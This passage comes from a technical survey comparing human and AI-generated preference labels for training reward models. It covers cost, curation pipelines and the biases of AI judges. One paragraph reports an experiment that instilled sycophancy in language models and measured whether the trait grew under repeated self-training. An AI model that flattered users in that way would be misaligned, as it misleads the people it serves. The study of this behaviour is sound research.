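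Ivison and colleagues found that datasets did well when the labeller, human or model, had rated separate qualities such as helpfulness instead of giving one overall verdict. HelpSteer, with 9,270 such human-rated examples, scored 58.0, almost the same as HH with 158,530. In a later comparison, *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that HelpSteer did worse than larger general-purpose datasets with mostly AI labels. They attribute this partly to its small size. A language model also rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. These comparisons show which dataset works best, but not whether it would have done better with human labels.

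### Spending the same amount on each

Comparing equal numbers of labels also doesn't suit a developer with a fixed budget, because human labels cost much more. In November 2026, *Human or Synthetic?* compared the two at equal cost. The researchers started with three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. They trained them to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts.

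For the synthetic data, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote the user's side of a conversation or a Reddit post in a randomly chosen persona, such as a particular kind of worker, and then wrote two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority result became the label. Removing repetitive examples and those of unsuitable length left about 105,000 helpfulness pairs and 110,000 summarisation pairs.

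Each helpfulness pair cost $0.0102 and each summarisation pair $0.0194, nearly all of it for the 32 votes. On helpfulness, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, and using one vote would have cut the total cost by about 95%. The study doesn't test whether these slightly noisier labels would have worked as well.

The researchers put the cost of a human pair at $1.30. The figure comes from a project that spent at least $60,000 on roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples of crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. It is therefore a rough estimate for a different kind of work, not the cost of making the study's human datasets. Varying the estimate between $1.00 and $1.60 didn't change the conclusions.

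| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The study also tested budgets of $200, $300 and $400. At each budget, the researchers trained the base model to imitate the winning answers, then used DPO on the pairs. They did this twice with different samples. For 2,048 test prompts, an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in HH or TL;DR.

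### An early plateau

Synthetic data matched or beat human labels at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and within the first $100 on summaries. After that, more synthetic pairs had little effect or made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest tracking this share as a warning sign that is easy to measure, because it moved in the opposite direction whenever the win rate changed by more than a point.

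This decline doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, because the larger budgets added new pairs and each run made the same number of passes through its data. The researchers suspect that later pairs added little new information, since one small model wrote all the answers and one judge labelled them. The policies may also have learned a flaw in that model's writing, or longer DPO training may have moved them too far from where they started.

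Policies trained on human labels improved slowly as spending on labels increased. On helpfulness, policies trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models with up to $1,000 of human data. With $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, policies trained on TL;DR's human labels never caught up with those trained on synthetic data. Llama reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human data, compared with 0.72 at its best with synthetic data.

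Training on a small amount of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. The model could already summarise fairly well, with a win rate of 0.41 before training. This fell to 0.20 after 230 human pairs, recovered to 0.42 after 6,000, and reached only 0.53 after 12,000, which cost $15,600. The researchers think a small dataset can damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it.

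Price explains only part of these results. The $100 synthetic dataset for helpfulness had about as many pairs as the $13,000 human one. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human pairs worked better than even 98,000 synthetic ones, so each human pair was considerably more useful. On summaries, about 5,000 synthetic pairs produced most of an improvement that 10,000 human pairs couldn't match, so synthetic data would have been the better choice even at the same price per pair.

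The synthetic data had some advantages, though. The helpfulness test used HH, and the researchers had shown the generator a sample conversation from HH and selected examples to match HH's lengths. HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in HH. For summaries, the instructions for labelling the synthetic pairs shared much of their wording with the instructions for grading the policies, including the advice to put little weight on the original poster's tone. TL;DR's annotators had worked years earlier without those instructions.

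Many of the early gains may also have little to do with preferences. Llama and Olmo started with summarisation win rates near zero, partly because base models tend to ramble, and the grading instructions penalised any summary that was longer than the post or included the model's planning. A policy can learn to write a short, clean summary just by imitating the winning answers. The main results don't show how much DPO added beyond imitation, so the source of the labels may have mattered less than the source of the answers.

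### Splitting the budget

The researchers also tried spending $13,000 on a mixture. The price difference limits the useful splits, because

synthetic pairs per human pair = (synthetic share of budget / human share) × (human price / synthetic price)

Human pairs cost about 130 times as much as synthetic ones, so a developer who spends 90% of the budget on human pairs still gets 14 synthetic pairs for each human one. The study therefore tested only splits that spent between 95% and 99% of the budget on human pairs. For helpfulness, the 95% split gives about 64,000 synthetic and 9,500 human pairs, and the 99% split gives about 13,000 synthetic and 9,900 human pairs.

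No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two pure sources. Llama's summaries scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with mixed data, below both the 0.59 from human data and the 0.72 from synthetic data. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution alone should give a result between those of the two pure sources. Summaries from the mixed-data policies averaged only 37 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data, so they may have left out too much.

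Other experiments with simple mixtures also found little benefit. Wang and colleagues mixed synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2 in five ratios, and the best mixture scored 85.8% on RewardBench, compared with 85.6% for HelpSteer2 alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels, and the policy trained with it beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. An equal mix did help in West-of-N, possibly because a teacher trained on the human labels produced the synthetic ones.

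In the fixed-budget study, the researchers tested no split close to the cheapest plausible mixture, a few hundred human pairs with many thousands of synthetic ones. They also pooled the two sources and did not use the human labels to correct the synthetic ones, which is what residual correction does. They suggest testing whether small amounts of targeted human data can raise the plateau reached with synthetic data.

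### Why Reddit votes made policies worse

Policies trained on one of the human datasets, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), did worse than the untrained baseline for all three base models, and spending more on SHP didn't help. SHP contains pairs of Reddit comments on the same post. A comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score despite being posted later, so its higher score can't be due to having had more time to collect votes.

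*Human or Synthetic?* gives three likely reasons. First, Reddit scores partly reward humour, visibility and fitting in with a community, so they are a poor measure of helpfulness. Second, the answers are forum comments, and imitating them makes a policy sound less like an assistant. Third, SHP produced the most variable answer lengths of any dataset in the study, which suggests it gives a policy no consistent style to learn.

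The researchers tried to clean the data by keeping only pairs from four question-and-answer communities, with one pair per post and a winner that had more than twice the loser's score. The policies still did badly. A strict score filter should remove many answers that won by chance, so the cause looks more like a systematic difference between what Reddit users vote for and what the test rewards.

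Earlier studies also found that SHP helps little. Lee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from it with either human or AI labels after adjusting for length. When Ivison and colleagues trained on 500,000 pairs from its successor, SHP-2, the average score rose only from 56.8 to 56.9. Truthfulness improved from 56.6 to 62.2, but coding fell from 45.1 to 40.3.

SHP might be more useful for training a reward model than it was for training these policies. A reward model only scores answers, so it wouldn't start writing like a forum user, but it could still learn to reward jokes.

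### Small policies and an AI judge

The fixed-budget study trained no explicit reward models, so it gives only indirect evidence about how well they generalise. Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models generalise better than DPO's implicit scores, so an explicit model might keep improving after a DPO policy has stopped. It might also reach the same plateau if the synthetic pairs contain nothing more to learn.

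All the policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small add-on sets of weights. The model that wrote the synthetic answers was no larger, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger one could raise the plateau or reach it at a different cost. This caveat is important in late 2026 because the best available models are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model.

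The win rates also depend on the judge, gpt-oss-20b, and AI judges can favour answers from models like themselves. To check its judgments, two of the study's authors labelled 50 of the same comparisons for each task, using the same instructions.

| Who is compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% | 60% |
| First author and AI judge | 72% | 78% |
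| Second author and AI judge | 76% | 66% |

With only 50 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. The judge agreed with the two authors roughly as often as the authors agreed with each other, but such a small check can't rule out a moderate bias towards policies trained on synthetic data. In a much larger sample, a second AI judge, Qwen3.8 27B, agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries. The evidence is weakest for summaries, where synthetic data had its clearest advantage but the two authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

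## Large reward-model pipelines that combine human and AI labels

Simply pooling human and synthetic pairs helped little in the fixed-budget study. Larger pipelines tend instead to use human labels to help decide which AI labels to trust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes one such pipeline in detail, including tests of what its human labels contributed.

### From 40 million public pairs to 26 million

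The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs.

Stage 1 covered up to a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators used the notes to label some of the pairs. The developers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones and looked for new pairs similar to those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, then

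number of similar pairs retrieved = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each pair the model got wrong therefore brought in eight new pairs, each pair it got right with 60% probability brought in four, and each pair it got right with 95% probability brought in one.

Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. Each model judged each pair more than once. The developers combined each model's verdicts, then combined the results across models. They added the new labels to the training data for the next round.

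Stage 2 processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without annotators. A pair stayed in if the best reward model from Stage 1 agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, AI judges decided, again guided by human-labelled examples. As a further filter, the developers trained a second reward model only on human-labelled pairs. A label passed this filter if the second model agreed with it and either the AI judges or the first reward model did too.

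The developers trained seven reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the about 26 million pairs that remained. They trained an experimental eighth model on the same data plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

### What the curation added

The developers compared several ways of curating data in the first of the eight rounds. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs improved AI curation by 0.9 points.

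One round may understate what AI judges can do, so the developers also ran all eight rounds without human guidance.

| Training data | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
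| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Eight rounds of AI filtering helped by only about two points compared with no curation. The developers put the advantage of human guidance at 8 to 9 points, but that includes the benefit of reversing labels. Without label reversal, the advantage is 4.8 points.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the seed model. If random labelling errors had been the main problem, that many extra pairs should have helped average them out. The lack of improvement fits systematic errors better, although the extra pairs may also have repeated what the model had already learned. A model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, however, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion weights.

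### How human the human labels were

Annotators in this pipeline had a lot of AI help. They had the AI-written notes and could use search engines and leading language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves. They checked code by having a language model run it. Language models also checked many of the objective questions in advance.

A separate experiment measured how much this help mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the seed model's score by 0.4 points. With the AI-written notes the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol and tools it was 3.2. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before curation already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Most of the benefit of human curation therefore came from people working with AI tools, and the experiment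 doesn't show that unaided people curate data better than AI judges.

The developers also had different labellers redo the human-verified pairs. AI judges working alone matched the original labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%, more than people without AI tools did. But this comparison put those people at a disadvantage, because people with AI tools had produced the original labels and the AI judges saw examples labelled by the same annotators.

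Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at a cost of 10 to 70 cents each. They prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The curated data is therefore cleaner partly because it contains less genuine disagreement, and the developers acknowledge that it may not fully capture minority preferences.

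### New prompts and misleading style

The table compares some of the resulting reward models with two earlier ones. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, and the hard section of RM-Bench tests resistance to misleading style.

| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | RM-Bench, hard section |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 54.0% |
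| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 86.5% |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 79.8% | 93.5% |

The smallest new model did about as well on these two tests as INF-ORM, which is over 100 times its size. The training data can't explain everything, though, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models were trained on the same pairs and still differ by 16 points on the hard section.

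The Llama-based model's advantage also disappears on *RMGAP*, where the right style depends on the prompt and the Qwen-based model does slightly better. Curation seems to have taught the Llama-based model to ignore elaborate style when the content is wrong, but it doesn't seem to have made the model especially good at recognising which style a user wants.

Public data can overlap with public benchmarks, so the developers removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for matches as short as five words. A language model reviewed these matches and found no real contamination. Copied test questions therefore probably don't explain the scores, although such searches can miss reworded questions.

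Training labels can also resemble test labels even when the two datasets share no text. The developers trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes agreed best with the human votes in the benchmark, at 69.4%, but it averaged 61.7 over all seven benchmarks, compared with 68.9 for a model trained on all the datasets together. If the 40 million pairs include those votes, as seems likely, part of the high agreement with people may come from learning the tastes of Arena users.

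The new reward models also produced better policies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. It reached 40.9 when trained with the new Llama-based reward model, compared with 34.4 with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. Language models grade all four benchmarks, so these gains could partly reflect preferences that the graders share with the AI labelers.

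### Learning from written critiques

In the Skywork pipeline, AI-written guidance helped people to label. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used human explanations to guide an AI. Its reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Training on labels alone can reward a bad critique, because the model can pick the right answer half the time by guessing.

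The researchers had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000, from HelpSteer3, came with human critiques. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. A smaller model learned to write such checklists for new pairs, and another learned to mark whether the reward model's critique made each point correctly, left it out or got it wrong. The critique's score is

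2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that makes three of five points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it omitted both of the other points, it would score 0.75, so an omission lowers the score less than a mistake does. The score counts only if the reward model also chooses the right answer. If all of its attempts at a pair fail, it gets the marked checklist, but not the correct choice, and tries again.

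The checklist writer continues training on the 48,000 pairs that have only labels. It receives more reward when its checklists give higher scores to critiques that end in the right choice.

Compared with reinforcement learning on the labels alone, this method raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Two of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3 and LitBench, come from the same sources as some of the training data. The gains are slightly larger without them, at 3.8 and 3.1 points, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting those sources.

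Most of the improvement depended on extending the critiques to other pairs. When Li, Wang and colleagues used the checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the larger model averaged 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. Accuracy and critique quality rose as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000. But the main comparisons don't include checklists that Qwen3.7-Max wrote without seeing a human critique, so some of the benefit may come from Qwen's own knowledge.

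The checklists also improved the reasons behind correct choices. GPT-5.5 judged the critique unreliable in 17% of the larger model's correct choices with the full method, compared with 26% without the critique score. A policy trained with the full method's reward model scored 87.1% on an instruction-following test, compared with 83.7% when the reward model had learned from labels alone and 84.8% before training. This fits Lai and colleagues' earlier finding that faulty justifications can matter even when benchmark accuracy looks fine.

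### When a reward model disputes a public label

Frequent errors in public labels would help explain why 12 million uncurated pairs added nothing. Djuhera and colleagues looked for errors by scoring five public datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the labelled winner the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Its scores conflicted with the labels less often in the fifth, a collection of code with deliberately inserted bugs.

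FsfairX may be wrong when it disagrees with a dataset's label, though the researchers call such pairs misaligned. It matches only 63.1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena. Suppose 90% of a dataset's labels are correct, FsfairX is right on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The labels and FsfairX will then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, and FsfairX will be wrong on about 70% of the rest.

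Many disputed pairs may also have no clear winner. Some answers are nearly identical, and in UltraFeedback, both answers sometimes have the same rating, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary. FsfairX also isn't fully independent of the five datasets, because it was trained partly on one of them, UltraFeedback.

The Skywork developers had people check disputes of this kind. When an older Skywork reward model disagreed with a public label, people judged the model correct only 57% to 61% of the time. When the filter that combined the two Stage 1 reward models disagreed with a label, they judged the filter correct 92% of the time. Disagreement with a label is therefore much stronger evidence of an error when the reward model was trained on carefully verified human labels. Even then, people disagreed with 14% of the labels that the filter kept.

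Filtering with FsfairX still seems to help a little. Djuhera and colleagues trained two policies with DPO on HelpSteer3. Removing the pairs whose labels disagreed with FsfairX's scores raised the policies' results by 0.3 to 0.5 points on each of two groups of tests. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered the results by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Their filtered mixture of all five datasets beat the best single dataset by 2.1 to 2.5 points despite being 30% smaller. But they also selected the mixture for clear prompts and a good balance of tasks, so removing pairs with disputed labels explains only part of that gain.

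### Sending people the doubtful labels

Another way to use a disputed label is to ask a person about it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, begin with a language model that labels every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They rank the training pairs by

score of the answer the AI chose − score of the answer it rejected

A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of the AI's choices. A gap near zero or below means the reward model couldn't learn the label or learned something that contradicts it. Such labels are more often wrong, so annotators check pairs from that end of the ranking. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeats the process.

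On HH and TL;DR, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. DPO policies trained on the resulting labels outperformed those trained on all the human labels. However, the accuracy figures count the datasets' own human labels as correct.

The method is also better at finding the AI's inconsistent mistakes than its consistent ones. Suppose the AI usually prefers longer answers. The reward model will learn this preference and give large positive gaps to pairs in which the longer answer won. People check fewer than 0.1% of pairs from that part of the ranking, which is fewer than 100 in a dataset of 100,000. Checking that many should reveal an AI that has misunderstood the task but could easily miss a moderate bias. Residual correction therefore needs human labels on a representative sample, which pairs chosen for looking doubtful are not.

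### Asking an AI judge about unfamiliar pairs

AI labels can also help after the reward model is trained. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons during reinforcement learning and sends the rest to a slower AI judge that reasons before it answers.

The difficulty is knowing when to ask. A predicted probability near 50% can mean that people are divided, as with the gold and silver necklaces, or that the reward model has seen nothing similar. The researchers expect a judge to help mainly with unfamiliar pairs, since no judge can settle a real difference in taste. They therefore measure unfamiliarity separately:

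P(A preferred to B) = σ(g / u), where u = √(1 + λ × distance from the training data)

Here g is the predicted score gap and λ is a constant. The distance is small when the training data contains many pairs with similar internal states. When g is 2, the probability is 88% for a familiar pair with u = 1 and 73% for an unfamiliar pair with u = 2. Dividing by u makes the prediction less confident but never changes which answer the reward model prefers. If u is above a chosen threshold, the judge decides instead.

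This requires a reward model that reads both answers together. With an ordinary reward model, only the difference between two scores matters, so uncertainty about a single score has no clear meaning.

Xu, Lu and colleagues trained their reward model on HelpSteer2 preferences. It was more uncertain on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on data like its training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and produced better policies. Much of the potential gain comes from the judge's strength on unfamiliar material. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% on the hard section of RM-Bench, where an older Skywork reward model scored below 50%.

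Unfamiliarity is a good sign of errors caused by limited data, but a poor sign of inherited bias. If a reward model had learned to favour length, a pair with one long and one short answer would register as familiar, so the pipeline would never send it to the judge.

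## Biases in model-made labels and in the tests that use them

The large pipelines all use AI judges at some stage, so their reward models can learn the judges' biases as well as the annotators'. Whether AI labels are less biased than human ones depends on the judge, and a test graded by a similar model may not show the difference.

### The same pairs labelled by people and by judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of people and twelve language models on the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human verdicts. Always giving the most common human verdict would have matched 66.0%. Newer models have since overtaken all twelve, so current models may do better.

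Ties caused much of the disagreement. Annotators called a tie in 95% of the safety comparisons and 72% of the truthfulness ones, while the judges picked a winner far more often. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports the same pattern for 175 pairs of conversations. Annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, and the two AI judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Annotators still agreed with the judges more often (59%) than with each other (47%), which suggests that the judges were more consistent. But when two answers are equally good, a judge that always picks a winner adds noise if it chooses at random, and trains the reward model to favor length if it chooses the longer answer.

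Many judges also favour the answer shown first. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, the average judge picked the first answer both times in 15% of comparisons and the second both times in 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed either pattern in about 3%. Position bias is fairly harmless in training data, because developers can randomise the order or have the judge compare each pair in both orders. Randomising turns the bias into noise, which averages out over more labels.

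Collecting more labels from AI judges doesn't remove their length bias. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, judges and people were equally likely to choose the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but judges chose it 9 percentage points more often than people did when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Replacing the human labels with AI ones would have strengthened the preference for length in most of the languages tested, but not in Hindi, where judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than people did.

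Stronger judges are usually less biased. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured length bias by padding answers with an innocuous string of text. The bias was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. One MiniMax model still changed 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

A judge's length bias can pass into a policy trained on its labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a policy trained on GPT-4o's preference labels with one trained on pairs where the larger model's answer was always labeled the winner. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper gives GPT-4o's preference for length as the likely cause but doesn't test this directly.

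Examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its labels. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly examples of acceptable answers accepted about 82% of new answers, 20 to 30 points more than the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. The judge accepted or rejected single answers, so the result may not apply to comparing pairs of answers. But pipelines such as Skywork's also give their judges labelled examples, and a skewed selection could affect millions of labels.

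### Answers from the judge's own family

A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models to separate these explanations. They fitted each judge's scores to the human ratings, then estimated how many extra points the judge gave its own answers and those of related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both kinds of answer. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

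Some apparent self-preference may instead reflect poor judgment in general, since a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's bad answers with equally bad ones from other models. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning on average, only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance.

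Some of the effect seems real, though. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both annotators and unrelated judges. They found self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with its own or a related model. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety.

### Biases that judges share with people

Most judges are chat models trained on preference labels. Annotators' preference for longer responses can therefore pass through a reward model to a chat model, and then to the labels that model gives as a judge.

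Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through training and had each version judge pairs of short stories. Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories, but barely changed their preference for predictable writing. The estimated increase in that preference was always under one point, although an increase of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most. Earlier research found that human annotators favour familiar text, so judges don't necessarily pick up every human bias. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4, not people, rated the preference data for one of the families, Zephyr.

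Residual correction can't remove a bias that judges share with people, because it treats the human labels as correct. Evidence from outside the labelling task may reveal such biases. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level, and scored all the answers for logic, emotion and expression.

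In the AI answers meant to be more engaging, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The more popular real answers tended to have more emotion and memorable expression, and very slightly less explicit reasoning. A statistical model trained on the AI answers predicted their intended engagement level with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation with the ranking of real answers was −0.07. Four language models that ranked the real answers directly also did poorly, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

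This doesn't show that AI labels are wrong, because votes partly reward humour and visibility, as the poor results from training on Reddit votes suggest. A follow-up test used 100 annotators and 134 comparisons between an AI answer and a real one. Annotators thought the real answer seemed more human 93% of the time, but said they would rather like or endorse the AI answer 60% of the time. The gap may therefore come partly from the difference between comparing answers side by side and voting on a website, rather than from a difference between models and people. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which answer a person wrote may have influenced which one annotators endorsed, because both questions were on the same screen.

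### Why more votes don't remove a shared error

Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs. In 80 of them, it picks the better answer 80% of the time. In the other 20, the worse answer is longer, and the judge picks the better one only 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developer asks the judge about each pair several times and takes the majority vote, assuming that the votes are independent.

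| Votes per pair | Correct labels, 80 ordinary pairs | Correct labels, 20 misleading pairs | Correct labels, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 77% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Voting removes the random mistakes, so overall accuracy rises. On the misleading pairs, it also removes the judge's occasional correct answers. A reward model trained on these labels would get data that is less noisy but favors length more consistently.

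Real judges gain less than this from extra votes because they tend to repeat their mistakes. When Yang, Hou and Yang increased the number of votes from Qwen3 1.7B on the LLMBar benchmark from one to three to five, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.94, where 1 would mean that the votes on each pair were either all right or all wrong.

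Using different models helps somewhat. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had each answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for annotators who share working conditions also applies here, and gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

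9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the panel's effective number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On pairs from the original RewardBench, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent votes.

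The judges in *PRIMEAPE* also shared many mistakes. In 9% of comparisons, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's. In more than half of those cases, the annotator had called a tie.

### Repeated self-training

If a model learns from its own labels or answers, a small bias could grow with each round of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by giving language models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly training them on their own output. When each round trained the original model to imitate the previous round's answers, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In a similar experiment with documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

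With DPO, the winning answers came from the latest model and the losing ones from the original. The traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the latest model, but they mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original. This supports training a fresh reward model each round, as several pseudo-labelling methods do.

In the DPO experiment, the newer model's answer is always labeled the winner, so every label rewards the trait. A real judge would presumably reject some extreme answers. Roe and colleagues also studied the models that write answers, not reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about pseudo-labels.

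There is also evidence that repeated self-training helps. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) took a model that judges answers about images and trained it for four rounds on its own filtered judgements. The model improved by about 10% in the first round and 3% in each later one. But a benchmark score can rise while a bias grows, particularly if the benchmark's labels share that bias.

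### Circular evaluation

Evaluation becomes circular when the same model, or a similar one, labels both the training data and the test set. As with biased annotators, a reward model that has learned the judge's bias then scores better on the test. If an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a reward model that always picks the longer one will match 70% of the judge's labels, while one with no length bias will match 50%. Both would match 50% of labels from people who don't care about length.

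Tests of policies have the same problem when the grader shares the judge's biases. Developers may then choose data and settings that fit the grader, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. They call the model that writes the data the generator and the model that learns from it the student. The generator and judge can be related in three ways:

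- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or by learning from its answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base versions, which had not been trained as assistants, to avoid earlier influence from other models. The trained models then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged their answers.

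For each pair of students, the leakage score averages this quantity over the two:

(win rate from the student's own generator − average win rate from both generators) / average win rate from both generators

If each generator gives its own student a 62% win rate and the other generator gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. Both generators judge the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself.

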